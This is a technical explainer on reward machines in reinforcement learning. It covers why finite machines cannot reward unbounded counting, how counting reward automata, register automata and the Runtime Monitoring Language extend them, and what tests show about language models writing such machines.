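# Reward machines with counters and numeric features for reinforcement learning

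## Reward machines and why unbounded counting defeats them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a program, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it learns to increase the total. Somebody has to write the code that computes the rewards, and a reward machine is one way to write it. It is a small automaton (a set of states with rules for moving between them) that tracks the events of a task and gives rewards according to the stage the task has reached. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea. A reward machine lets a designer reward a task that has several stages, and an agent with access to the machine can use its structure to learn faster.

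A reward machine has finitely many states. It needs only two working states for "fetch a coffee, then bring it to the office", but no finite number is enough for "deliver exactly as many parcels as you picked up" when the number of parcels is unlimited. Several groups have since added counters, memory cells or numeric features to the machine.

### Markov decision processes and Q-learning

Reinforcement learning usually models the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), a reward function r(s, a, s′) and a discount factor γ, with 0 < γ ≤ 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the reward only on these and the next state, not on earlier states or actions.

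The agent tries to maximise its expected discounted return:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 1 if it comes on the next step, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later, so the agent does better to finish sooner. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The Q-value q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. An agent that knows the Q-values of the best policy can act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

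Tabular Q-learning estimates those best values from experience. It keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, and after a step from s to s′ with reward r it shifts the entry towards a new target:

q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max q(s′, a′) − q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α sets the size of the shift. If s′ ends the episode, the target is r alone. The algorithm does not require p. It converges to the optimal values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate. This guarantee depends on the Markov property, because an entry can converge to the right value only if the state contains everything about the past that is relevant to future rewards.

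### A reward that depends on the past

In a corridor of three cells, the office is on the left, a coffee machine is on the right, and the agent starts in the middle. The agent can step left or right. It picks up coffee by entering the right-hand cell and earns a reward of 1 for entering the office with coffee. The environment state is only the agent's current cell.

Stepping left from the middle cell into the office gives a reward of 0 at the start of the episode and 1 after a visit to the coffee machine. The state, action and next state are the same in both cases, so no function r(s, a, s′) can describe this reward, which makes it non-Markovian. In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues formally define such a reward as a function from the whole finite history of states and actions to a number.

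Q-learning over the three cells goes wrong here in a simple way. The table has a single entry for "middle, left", and experience pulls it sometimes towards 0 and sometimes towards 1. Nor is there a good fixed choice for the middle cell. An agent that always goes left never gets coffee, and one that always goes right never reaches the office. (An agent that chooses at random will stumble through the task eventually, but late.)

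A designer could fix this manually by adding a "has coffee" flag to the environment state. In *Lecture 2*, a set of university slides on reward machines, Alechina and Logan note that Markovian rewards work poorly for a similar office task unless someone makes this kind of task-specific change to the MDP. The reward machine tracks the same information systematically, without changing the environment.

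### The labelling function and the machine

The machine takes sets of propositions as input, not raw environment states. The designer picks a finite set P of propositions, each standing for an event that matters to the task, and supplies a labelling function L, which maps each step (s, a, s′) to the set of propositions true of that step. In the corridor, P = {c, o}. L returns {c} for a step that ends at the coffee machine, {o} for a step that ends in the office, and the empty set for a step that ends in the middle. Everything that follows assumes these labels are correct.

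Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define a reward machine as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

- U is a finite set of states, and u₀ is the one in which the machine starts.
- F is a finite set of terminal states, which end the task.
- The transition function δᵤ takes the current machine state and the current label and gives the next machine state.
- The reward function δᵣ gives, for each machine state, an ordinary Markovian reward function over (s, a, s′). In the "simple" version it takes a machine state and a label and gives a number directly.

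The simple version is enough for the coffee task:

| Machine state | Label of the step | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee yet) | {c} | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | {o} or empty | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ (has coffee) | {o} | end | 1 |
| u₁ | {c} or empty | u₁ | 0 |

Suppose the agent first walks left into the office, then right to the coffee machine, then left back to the office. The labels are {o}, empty, {c}, empty, {o}. The reward machine stays in u₀ for two steps, moves to u₁ on the third, stays there on the fourth and ends on the fifth. The rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. Both arrivals in the office have the label {o}, but they earn different rewards because the reward machine is in u₀ at the first and u₁ at the second.

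Published definitions vary slightly, but the differences do not affect what the machine can count. The 2018 paper attached the reward to the pair of old and new machine states, and let the label depend only on the environment state the agent arrives in. Camacho and colleagues let the label depend on the whole step, which makes it easier to name events such as movement. Recent work still uses a finite machine. *Leveraging Reward Machines for Efficient Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Aronis, Dastani and colleagues, 2026) uses the 2020 form, and *RM-VLM* (2026) is closer to the 2018 form.

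### Pairing the two states

The reward in the corridor is non-Markovian over cells, but it is Markovian over pairs of a cell and a machine state. These pairs are the states of the product MDP. Its transition probabilities come straight from the environment:

p′(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The environment moves as before, and the machine updates its state deterministically from the label. Once the machine reaches a terminal state, it stays there and gives no reward. The reward for a step of the product is the one δᵣ gives in machine state u. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that any policy for the product has the same expected discounted return in the original task, and vice versa, so solving the product solves the task.

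The corridor has three cells and the machine has three states if the terminal one counts, which makes nine pairs. The agent can reach five of them. With γ = 0.9, the optimal Q-values in the middle cell come out as follows:

| Pair | Go left | Go right |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨middle, u₀⟩ | 0.656 | 0.81 |
| ⟨middle, u₁⟩ | 1 | 0.81 |

The agent should go right without coffee and left with it. The single contradictory entry has become two entries, each with a definite value. Q-learning runs on the product without modification, except that its table has one more index. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), a paper on noisy rewards, describes a reward machine as keeping just enough memory to turn a non-Markovian reward back into a Markovian one.

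This memory makes the table grow in proportion to the number of machine states, which slows learning. The agent can offset some of the slowdown with counterfactual experience, which reuses one environment step to learn about machine states the agent was not in.

### Regular languages

Automata theory describes exactly how much history a finite machine can keep. If each label is treated as a letter, the history of an episode is a string of letters. A language is a set of strings, such as all the histories that deserve a reward. A regular language is one that a regular expression can describe. A regular expression is a pattern built from single letters by putting patterns one after another, choosing between patterns, and repeating a pattern any number of times. For example, the pattern "anything, then c, then anything, then o" covers the histories that contain a completed coffee delivery.

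The regular languages are also exactly the languages that deterministic finite automata (DFAs) recognise. A DFA reads a string letter by letter, moves between finitely many states and accepts or rejects the string according to the state in which it ends. A reward machine is a DFA that outputs rewards instead of accepting or rejecting, so it has the same limit.

Toro Icarte and colleagues list loops, conditional rules, interleaved sequences and safety constraints among the things a reward machine can express. In their office world, one machine rewards the agent for repeatedly visiting four locations in order, and another ends the episode without reward if the agent steps on a decoration. A reward machine with a single state can express any Markovian reward function. Reward machines can also express a non-Markovian reward function if it depends on the history only through which of finitely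 many regular expressions the history matches. They cannot express a reward that depends on how many times the agent has reached a state, an example Toro Icarte and colleagues give.

### The pigeonhole argument

In the parcel task, for example, the agent must collect all its parcels before delivering any. It earns a reward of 1 on the delivery that makes the number delivered equal the number collected, and 0 at every other step. If A is collecting a parcel and B is delivering one, the histories that earn the reward, ignoring steps where neither happens, are AB, AABB, AAABBB and so on. These form the language A^N B^N for N ≥ 1.

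Suppose somebody offers a reward machine for this task with k states, terminal ones included.

1. Run the machine on the k + 1 histories A, AA, AAA, and so on up to k + 1 A's. There are more histories than states, so at least two of them must leave the machine in the same state. Say they contain i and j A's, with i smaller than j.
2. Continue both histories with i B's. The next machine state and the reward depend only on the current machine state and the label. Both runs therefore pass through the same states and give the same rewards from here on.
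3. In the shorter history the last B completes the task and must earn 1. In the longer one j − i parcels are still undelivered, so the same B must earn 0. The machine gives the same reward in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

Since k was arbitrary, no finite machine works for every N. OpenDSA, an online computer science textbook, describes the counts as pigeons and the states as pigeonholes. In a machine with three states, two of the histories A, AA, AAA and AAAA must lead to the same state. If these are A and AAA, a machine that correctly gives the reward after AB also gives it after AAAB, when two parcels are still on the trolley.

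The proof does not apply if the environment state shows the number of parcels left, because a full reward machine outputs functions of the environment step, so the reward could depend on that number directly. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) presents an environment that hides the count, a grid in which the agent observes only its position and the letter there. The letter A turns into B after N visits, with a new N for each episode, and the agent must then see B once and C exactly N times. The single B between the As and Cs does not affect the proof.

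### Counting with a limit and without one

The proof relies on infinitely many counts. If N is bounded, the proof fails and a finite machine is easy to write. To reward the tenth coffee, a machine needs one state for each count from 0 to 9 and a terminal state, 11 in all. For A^N B^N with N at most M, it needs M + 1 states to record how many parcels the agent has collected. It needs another M − 1 to record how many remain once delivery has begun, because a further A is then a mistake. With the terminal state, the total is 2M + 1, or 21 for M = 10. The pigeonhole argument also shows that the machine can't be made much smaller, since the histories with 1 to M A's must all lead to different states.

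The number of states a reward machine needs depends on how many different counts it must distinguish, not on how large the count grows. A reward that depends on whether the number of coffees is odd or even takes two states, however long the episode lasts. A reward for at least ten coffees takes 11 states.

The literature is often careless about the distinction between bounded and unbounded counting. In their two papers, Toro Icarte and colleagues name counting as inexpressible without mentioning a limit, but they are discussing rewards that separate histories in ways no regular expression can, and on that reading they are right. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, call reward machines unsuitable for counting. Bester and colleagues go furthest, writing that any problem that involves counting visits to a state "cannot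 be solved using these methods". That is too strong, and their own experiment contradicts it. For comparison, they gave ordinary reward machines a task of the same kind, with a separate machine for each value of N. Those machines solved the task, and the number of states they needed grew linearly with N.

The paper describes N as uniformly distributed over all the natural numbers. No such distribution exists, so any real run must draw N from a finite range or favour some values over others. The paper also caps the length of an episode, and an agent that has at most H steps cannot visit anything more than H times. Under such a cap, a finite reward machine for the task always exists, but it can be large. A limit of 1,000 parcels requires about 2,000 states, and changing the limit requires a new machine. Tracking two independent counts multiplies the possibilities, so two counts from 0 to 10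 already give 121 combinations.

Researchers have extended the machine in three directions. Bester and colleagues propose a counting reward automaton, which has counters that it can raise, lower and test for zero, so one small machine works for every N. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack, which is another way to reach languages beyond the regular ones. Donnelly and colleagues build the reward machine on a language for monitoring software as it runs, which gives it registers to store a value from one event and compare it with later events. *Numeric Reward Machines* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) adds numeric features that let the machine respond to quantities in the environment, such as the distance to a piece of gold. The later version in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas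 and colleagues, 2025) allows only discrete variables with finite bounds, so it saves the designer work but does not extend what a finite machine can express.

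## Writing a reward with counters

A counting reward automaton (CRA) is a reward machine with a fixed number of counters, each holding a non-negative integer. On every environment step, the machine can add a constant to each counter, and its next move can depend on which counters are at zero. Bester and colleagues based the CRA on the counter machine, which Fischer, Meyer and Rosenberg described in 1968, and added a reward output.

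### The definition

A CRA with k counters is a tuple ⟨U, F, Σ, Δ, δ, λ, u₀⟩:

- U is a finite set of working (non-terminal) states, u₀ is the one in which the machine starts, and F is a finite set of terminal states.
- Σ is the set of possible labels, which are the subsets of the propositions P.
- Δ is the set of possible outputs, which are reward functions over (s, a, s′).
- The transition function δ takes the current state, the label and a zero-test vector. It gives the next state and a change for each counter.
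- The output function λ takes the same three arguments and gives a reward function.

The zero-test vector Z(c) has one bit per counter, 0 if the counter is at zero and 1 otherwise. If two counters stand at 0 and 7, the vector is (0, 1), and it would still be (0, 1) if the second stood at 7,000. In symbols, the transition function is

δ: U × (Σ ∪ {ε}) × {0, 1}ᵏ → (U ∪ F) × ℤᵏ

The machine's configuration is the pair ⟨u, c⟩, where u is its current state and c its counter values. At each step, the machine receives a label σ, computes Z(c), and looks up δ(u, σ, Z(c)), which gives a next state u′ and a vector of changes m. It then moves to u′ and sets the counters to c + m. The reward for the step comes from λ(u, σ, Z(c)), so it depends on the old state and the old counters.

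The symbol ε stands for an empty input, which lets a counter machine make a transition without reading anything. The learning algorithms in the paper never use ε and pass δ a label on every call.

The changes in m are constants that the designer writes into the table. A CRA can add 1 or subtract 3, but it cannot double a counter or ask in one step whether a counter equals 5. To check that two counts are equal, it has to count one down against the other. (These restrictions cost convenience more than reach, since two counters are already enough to simulate any Turing machine.)

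Many tasks need only a number as the reward. Bester and colleagues call a machine that outputs numbers instead of reward functions a constant counting reward automaton. It is a special case of the CRA, because the number 0.5 is equivalent to a reward function that returns 0.5 for every (s, a, s′). Bester's 2024 master's thesis splits δ into one function for the next state and one for the counter changes, but the machine is the same.

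Any ordinary reward machine can be written as a CRA. The designer keeps its states, leaves all counters at zero, and copies its transitions and rewards into the rows where the zero test gives 0. Bester and colleagues use this construction to prove that a CRA can emulate any reward machine using the same number of states and transitions. The two-stage coffee task therefore needs no extra states or transitions as a CRA, and a designer can start with an ordinary reward machine and add a counter if the task needs one.

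### Counting letters

The paper's running example is the letter grid, where A turns into B after N visits and the agent must produce the sequence A^N B C^N. The agent moves in four directions, and a letter counts as seen each time the agent enters its cell. The paper's uniform distribution for N is impossible, so the thesis uses a geometric distribution in the example and draws N from 1 to 3 in the experiments.

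The machine has two working states and one counter. In u₀ it counts the A's, and in u₁ it counts the C's back down:

| State | Label | Counter before the step | Change | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | {A} | any | +1 | u₀ | 0 |
| u₀ | {B} | above 0 | 0 | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | {C} or empty | any | 0 | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ | {C} | above 0 | −1 | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ | {B} or empty | above 0 | 0 | u₁ | 0 |
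| u₁ | any | 0 | 0 | end | 1 |

For N = 2, leaving out steps onto cells without a letter until the sequence is complete, the run looks like this:

| Event | Configuration before | Zero test | Change | Configuration after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ⟨u₀, 0⟩ | 0 | +1 | ⟨u₀, 1⟩ | 0 |
| A | ⟨u₀, 1⟩ | 1 | +1 | ⟨u₀, 2⟩ | 0 |
| B | ⟨u₀, 2⟩ | 1 | 0 | ⟨u₁, 2⟩ | 0 |
| C | ⟨u₁, 2⟩ | 1 | −1 | ⟨u₁, 1⟩ | 0 |
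| C | ⟨u₁, 1⟩ | 1 | −1 | ⟨u₁, 0⟩ | 0 |
| any further step | ⟨u₁, 0⟩ | 0 | 0 | end | 1 |

The agent finishes the task at the second C, but the reward comes one step later. The machine tests the counter before subtracting from it, so the counter is still 1 when tested at the second C. The subtraction then brings it to zero, which the machine can only react to on the next step.

This delay discounts the reward by one extra factor of γ, so with γ = 0.9 a completed task is worth 10% less than it would be if the reward came on time. The reward also goes to whatever action the agent takes next, because the last row accepts any label. That action may be a third C, so the history AABCCC earns the reward although it has one C too many. In the worst case, the episode hits its step limit on the last C, and the agent gets no reward for a completed task.

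The delay is mostly harmless for learning to solve the letter task, since it is the same for every successful episode. It matters more when comparing the counting machine with a finite one. The thesis includes a finite machine for N = 3 that gives its reward on the last C. That machine also ends the episode with no reward if a letter arrives out of turn, whereas the counting machine stays in u₀ if the agent visits C too early. An agent that produces CAAABCCC therefore gets a reward from the counting machine but fails at its first letter with the finite one. The two machines specify slightly different tasks, and the counting machine also accepts some histories outside the language A^N B C^N.

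The delay arises because counter machines come from string recognition. In the paper's appendix, a counter machine for A^N B^N accepts a string if the counter is at zero once the input has run out. A recogniser's counter can be checked after the string ends, but a reward automaton has to give the reward on a particular step, with no information about which step will be the last.

The designer can remove the delay by storing one less than the true count. In the letter task, the B edge only needs to subtract 1. After the B, a C with the counter above zero subtracts 1, and a C with the counter at zero ends the task with a reward of 1. An empty label changes nothing in u₁, whatever the counter's value. For N = 2, the configurations become ⟨u₀, 1⟩, ⟨u₀, 2⟩, ⟨u₁, 1⟩ and ⟨u₁, 0⟩, and the second C earns the reward. This version needs no extra state. The thesis includes a drawing of the unfolded task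 for N = 3 that seems to follow this version, since the counter values after the B are 2, 1, 0 and the last C earns the reward.

The parcel task A^N B^N has no separate letter in the middle at which the machine could do the subtraction. Instead, the machine can record the first parcel in its state and only the others in the counter, which takes one more working state. A delivery with the counter at zero is then the last one, and the machine gives the reward immediately.

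### Mail and coffee

The second example machine needs two counters. Its environment is the office grid from the earlier work on reward machines. The agent starts in a fixed place, moves in four directions and observes only its position. The grid has a mail room, a coffee machine, an office with people in it, and some decorations that break if the agent walks into them. The amount of mail is random, and in the thesis it is 1, 2 or 3 items with equal probability.

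The agent must collect all the mail, make one coffee for each item, and then deliver the mail and coffee. It fails immediately if it breaks a decoration, makes the wrong number of coffees or tries to deliver the wrong number of items. The machine needs two counters, and it raises the second while lowering the first for each coffee. With only one counter, counting down the coffees would erase the number needed for the deliveries.

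Bester and colleagues give their machine three working states, one each for collecting mail, making coffee and delivering. The table below shows one way to define the transitions. It uses five propositions: m (the agent picks up an item of mail), e (it finds the mail room empty), k (it makes a coffee), p (it delivers one item with its coffee) and d (it breaks a decoration). The e edge subtracts 1 to avoid a late reward.

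| State | Label | Counters before the step | Change | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (collecting) | {m} | any | (+1, 0) | u₀ | 0 |
| u₀ | {e} | first above 0 | (−1, 0) | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ (making coffee) | {k} | first above 0 | (−1, +1) | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ | {k} | first at 0 | (0, 0) | u₂ | 0 |
| u₂ (delivering) | {p} | second above 0 | (0, −1) | u₂ | 0 |
| u₂ | {p} | second at 0 | (0, 0) | end | 1 |
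| any | {d}, or k or p out of turn | any | (0, 0) | end | 0 |

Any other label leaves the configuration as it is. With two items of mail, a successful run goes like this:

| Event | Configuration after | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| m | ⟨u₀, (1, 0)⟩ | 0 |
| m | ⟨u₀, (2, 0)⟩ | 0 |
| e | ⟨u₁, (1, 0)⟩ | 0 |
| k | ⟨u₁, (0, 1)⟩ | 0 |
| k | ⟨u₂, (0, 1)⟩ | 0 |
| p | ⟨u₂, (0, 0)⟩ | 0 |
| p | end | 1 |

When the agent makes the second coffee, the first counter is at zero, which marks this coffee as the last one. If the agent makes a third coffee, k is out of turn in u₂ and the episode ends without a reward. If it tries to deliver after only one coffee, p is out of turn in u₁. The same table works whether there are two items of mail or two hundred.

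### How much smaller the machine is

Bester and colleagues compared the size of their office machine with that of an ordinary reward machine for the same task. As the maximum amount of mail grows, the CRA stays the same size, but the reward machine grows because it needs a separate state for each combination of stage and counter values.

The thesis gives a formula. If no counter can exceed Γ, its general construction replaces a CRA by a reward machine with |U ∪ F| · (Γ + 1)ᵏ states. This is unfolding in its crudest form, because it creates a state for every configuration, including those the task can never reach. For the office machine in the table above, with at most M items of mail and Γ = M, the numbers are:

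| Maximum mail M | CRA states, with the terminal one | Finite machine, reachable configurations only | Finite machine, thesis formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 14 | 64 |
| 10 | 4 | 77 | 484 |
| 100 | 4 | 5,252 | 40,804 |

There are M + 1 reachable configurations for collecting, M(M + 1)/2 for making coffee, M for delivering and one terminal state. For large M, most of them are in the coffee stage because both counters vary there. The total grows quadratically, so the thesis's statement that the number of states "quickly explodes" is a little strong, but writing out the 5,252 states for M = 100 by hand would still be tedious.

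The number of transitions follows the same pattern. A CRA's table has |U| · 2ᵏ · |Σ| rows, one for each combination of working state, zero-test vector and label. The unfolded machine's table has |U| · (Γ + 1)ᵏ · |Σ| rows. With the five propositions above and M = 10, the CRA has 384 rows and the unfolded machine has 11,616. In practice, a designer writes far fewer rows for either machine, since one logical formula can cover many labels.

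These figures support the claim that a counting machine is easier to write and to check. A designer can read the seven rows of the office table and see whether they are right. The thesis makes the stronger claim that reward machines are harder to specify "in all cases", but its proof does not support this. The proof counts the states of the machine that the construction produces, which may not be the smallest. For example, if a CRA has a counter that never changes, the construction still multiplies the number of states by Γ + 1, even though a finite machine of the original size would be enough.

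The thesis also measured the cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through a program) of the code for the two machines. The code for the finite machines became far more complex as the limit rose, but this measurement depends heavily on how someone writes the code. For the 2023 paper, Bester and colleagues generated their finite machines from a template that takes the maximum length as a parameter. A designer who does the same writes one template and lets a computer produce the thousands of states. The template still needs counting logic, so the designer ends up writing something like a counting machine.

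The small table also does not by itself make the learning problem smaller. An agent in the office still has to learn what to do in every configuration it can reach, and it can reach as many configurations as the trimmed finite machine has states.

### Mistakes a designer can make

The definition requires exactly one row for every combination of working state, label and zero-test vector. It is easy to write a machine that breaks this rule.

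Suppose the designer of the letter machine defines the A edge only for counter values above zero. When the first A arrives, the machine is in ⟨u₀, 0⟩ and no edge applies. If the code leaves the machine where it is when an edge is missing, the trace shows ⟨u₀, 0⟩ at every step of every episode. The agent never earns a reward, and its learning curve looks the same as that of an agent that is failing to learn. Code that stops with an error is much more helpful here.

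It is also easy to forget an edge for steps where nothing happens. The thesis's drawing of the letter machine has eight edges, and none of them covers an empty label in u₁ while the counter is above zero. The agent will normally produce empty labels in that state, because it has to leave the C cell before it can enter it again. The machine is surely meant to stay in u₁ on these steps, and the thesis's unfolded version for N = 3 has the missing loops.

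A decrement at zero is harder to spot. Counters must never go below zero, but the form of δ doesn't prevent a designer from writing −1 in a row where the zero test gives 0. Suppose the C edge in u₁ subtracts 1 whatever the counter's value, and no edge ends the task. The trace is then ⟨u₁, 2⟩, ⟨u₁, 1⟩, ⟨u₁, 0⟩, ⟨u₁, −1⟩. The zero test returns 0 only when the counter is exactly zero, so at −1 it returns 1, as if there were still C's to collect. Every further C then moves the counter further from zero. Some code prevents this by holding the counter at zero, but that hides the error. AABCC and AABCCC end in the same configuration, and the trace doesn't reveal the extra C. Larger decrements are also risky, because the zero test returns 1 for a counter at 1, but subtracting 2 takes it below zero.

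Two edges can also apply at once. In the thesis's PuckWorld task, a puck must stay close to three moving targets in turn, for N time steps each, while avoiding an enemy. Three counters hold the time steps remaining. In the first state, one edge subtracts 1 from the first counter whenever the puck is near the first target, whatever the counter's value. Another edge leads to the next state whenever the first counter is at zero, whatever the label. If the puck is near the first target and the first counter is at zero, both edges apply. One gives ⟨u₀, (−1, N, N)⟩ and the other gives ⟨u₁, (0, N, N)⟩. Code that tries the edges in order will take the first one that applies, so reordering the list can change the trace for the same sequence of labels. The thesis calls its drawing of this machine simplified, and the actual program may well settle the order.

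In the last state of the PuckWorld drawing, the edge for the third target subtracts from the second counter, presumably by mistake. A machine built from the drawing as printed would push the second counter below zero while the third stayed at N, and it would never give the final reward. The counters must also start at N for this task, but the definition has no place for starting values, and the thesis's algorithms set every counter to zero at the start of an episode. A machine that started at zero would leave its first state on the first step, or try to subtract from zero.

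Before training, a short program can loop over all combinations of state, label and zero-test vector (32 for the letter machine, 384 for the office machine) and check that exactly one edge applies to each and that none subtracts from a counter at zero. It should also flag any subtraction larger than 1. A wrong counter, as in PuckWorld, can pass this check. The designer has to find that kind of mistake by running a few traces by hand and comparing the configurations with what the task requires.

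### Having a language model write the machine

Bester and colleagues also tried to save the designer this work. They claim that a large language model can specify the machines their method needs from a plain-English description. In 2023, they tested this with ChatGPT on one task in the office grid, in which the agent had to pick up a single piece of mail and deliver it to someone without damaging any decorations.

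The conversation had two prompts. The first contained three events, M for collecting mail, P for delivering it and D for breaking a decoration, and a request for the formal language that matches the task. ChatGPT answered with a language containing the single string MP. The second prompt was a request for an automaton that recognises this language, with the transitions for every state and input. ChatGPT described an initial state, a state for "mail collected", an accepting state for "mail delivered" and a trap state for every wrong event. It said there were three states but listed four, though the transitions were correct. The automaton had no rewards or counters, so the rewards in the final machine had to come from a further step.

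The researchers then trained agents on the task with a deep Q-network (DQN), which replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network. The network had two hidden layers of 128 neurons and trained for 12,000 environment steps with a learning rate of 0.0001. They compared plain DQN with two versions that use counterfactual experience, one for finite reward machines and one for CRAs. Over 10 independent trials, these two versions performed about the same.

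This result is expected. The task is a very simple regular one, since only one sequence of events satisfies it, and the machine never changes a counter. Without counters, the two methods do the same computation, as Bester and colleagues point out. The experiment shows that ChatGPT could write a correct four-state automaton and that an agent could learn from the resulting reward. It gives no evidence that a language model can write a counting machine, which would have to handle the zero cases correctly and give the reward at the right time. The only support for the paper's general claim about specifying its machines from language is this one example.

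Language models have improved a lot since 2023, and newer work tests them more carefully, though still on finite machines. In *RM-VLM*, a language model first reads all the task descriptions for an environment and proposes a set of propositions. It then breaks each task into smaller reward machines and combines them. The researchers ran this 10 times on each of 12 tasks involving sequences, repeated loops, ordering rules and things to avoid. In 114 of the 120 runs, the resulting machine gave the same rewards as an expert's machine on every possible sequence of labels. The other six machines were malformed. When the model received the expert's propositions instead of its own, all 120 runs succeeded.

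This is much better evidence than a single conversation, but *RM-VLM* uses no counters and lists its machines' inability to capture counting as a limitation. The agents in its learning experiments also used the expert-written machines, so the study tested writing the machines and learning from them separately. It cites other recent systems that turn language into reward machines, including *ARM-FM* and *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, and describes none as using counters. That omission is weak evidence about what those systems can do, and other groups may have tried counting machines.

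The same kind of test would suit a CRA. A researcher could have a language model write machines for the letter and office tasks, run them and an expert's machines on all label sequences up to some length, and look for the first step where the rewards differ. An error in a zero case would show up in short sequences, often at the first A or just after the last C.

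## Writing a reward with stored values and parameters

A counting machine can record how often something happens, but it has no convenient way to use a number that comes with an event. Suppose a sign in the letter grid shows a number y, and the agent must then visit D exactly y times. A counter can track the visits, but the machine must first get y from the sign. A CRA's labels are sets of propositions, so the designer needs one proposition for "the sign shows 1", another for "the sign shows 2" and so on, each with its own row that adds the right constant to the counter. The machine can't handle any number that the designer didn't give a row.

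Comparing two values is even harder. Suppose the agent reads a code at the reception desk and must then find the door with that code. A finite machine can use one state per code if the codes come from a fixed list of 1,000. Without a fixed list, even a CRA fails, because it has finitely many labels, so two different codes must share a label.

### Register automata

The general model for tasks like this is the register automaton, a finite automaton with a fixed number of registers that each store one value. Its events carry values, as in code(417). A transition can have a guard, which compares the new value with the stored ones, and an assignment, which puts a value into a register. With a reward column added, the door task needs one register x:

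| State | Event | Guard | Assignment | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | code(d) | none | x := d | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ | door(d) | d = x | none | end | 1 |
| u₁ | door(d) | d ≠ x | none | u₁ | 0 |

Any other event leaves the configuration unchanged. For example, code(417) moves the configuration from u₀ to ⟨u₁, 417⟩. If door(202) comes next, the configuration stays the same because 202 is not the stored code. When door(417) follows, the code matches and the run ends with a reward of 1. The same three rows work for any set of codes.

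*Leveraging Restrictions to Optimize Register Automata Learning* (Fiterău-Broștean, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, an automaton that accepts sequences of at most three values that read the same in both directions. It accepts 3, 1, 3 and rejects 3, 1, 2. It needs only one register, which stores the first value. In this basic model the automaton can check only whether values are equal, so replacing every 3 with an 8 does not change whether it accepts a sequence, as long as 8 does not already occur there.

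Registers of this kind do not replace counters. In the parcel task A^N B^N, the events carry no values, so the registers have nothing to store and the machine is just an ordinary finite automaton. A task like the sign in the letter grid needs both a stored value and arithmetic on it.

### The Runtime Monitoring Language

Runtime monitoring means checking a running program's events against a specification. The Runtime Monitoring Language (RML) is a language for writing such specifications, and Donnelly and colleagues use its monitors as reward machines.

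An event in RML is a set of named values, such as action = move, direction = north, distance = 3. The designer writes patterns, called event types, that match events. The pattern move(x, y) matches any move, and the monitor binds x to the direction and y to the distance, so one pattern covers every distance.

A specification, or term, combines event types. One can follow another, two sequences can interleave, and a part can repeat or offer a choice. A bound variable keeps its value for later parts of the term, where an if-else can test it. After each event, the monitor rewrites the term into what remains to be done. One example in the paper requires an event a, then b with a number n, then c if n is above 2 and d otherwise:

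| Event | What remains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| a | b(n), then c if n > 2, else d | Currently False |
| b(3) | c | Currently False |
| c | nothing | Currently True |

If the second event had been b(2), the remaining term would have been d.

The monitor gives one of four verdicts after each event. True means the history satisfies the specification and will do so however it continues. Currently True means the history satisfies the specification now, but later events could change that. Currently False means the history does not satisfy the specification yet but still can, and False means it no longer can.

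A separate component turns the verdict into a reward. In the paper's main experiment, the agent receives 100 for Currently True, 0 for Currently False and −40 for False. It also receives 10 whenever the remaining term changes, and 2 the first time it encounters a new combination of environment state and term.

The agent receives the remaining term, with its stored values, alongside the environment state. An earlier system, RMLGym, gave the agent rewards based on the verdict but not the term, so the rewards were non-Markovian from the agent's point of view. A Q-table can use each distinct term as an index, but a neural network needs the term as a vector. Donnelly and colleagues note that a vector that only marks which values are active can lose information, and they suggest including numeric values in the vector directly. There can be infinitely many terms, and then the convergence guarantee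 for tabular Q-learning no longer holds, but their experiments need only finitely many.

### Two specifications in RML

The parcel task A^N B^N takes three lines:

- Main = A⟨1⟩
- A⟨n⟩ = a (A⟨n+1⟩ ∨ B⟨n−1⟩)
- B⟨n⟩ = if n > 0 then b B⟨n−1⟩ else b

The sign ∨ means "or", and n is a parameter that the monitor carries. On the history AABB, the remaining term goes from A⟨1⟩ to "A⟨2⟩ or B⟨0⟩", then to "A⟨3⟩ or B⟨1⟩". The first b selects B⟨1⟩ and leaves B⟨0⟩, and the second b leaves nothing. The verdict becomes Currently True on the last b, so the reward is not late. The n − 1 in the second line serves the same purpose as storing one less than the true count in a CRA.

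The task with the sign is A(N) B C D^N, in which the agent sees A once with a number N, then B, then C, then D exactly N times. Without the parts that skip blank squares, the specification is:

- Main = let n; a(n) b c D⟨n⟩
- D⟨n⟩ = if n > 0 then d D⟨n−1⟩ else all

If the last word, "all", accepts any continuation, as its name suggests, the verdict after the last D should be True by the paper's definition. According to the appendix, however, the verdict is Currently True, and True never occurs in this task. A designer who attaches the reward to only one of these verdicts should check which one the monitor returns.

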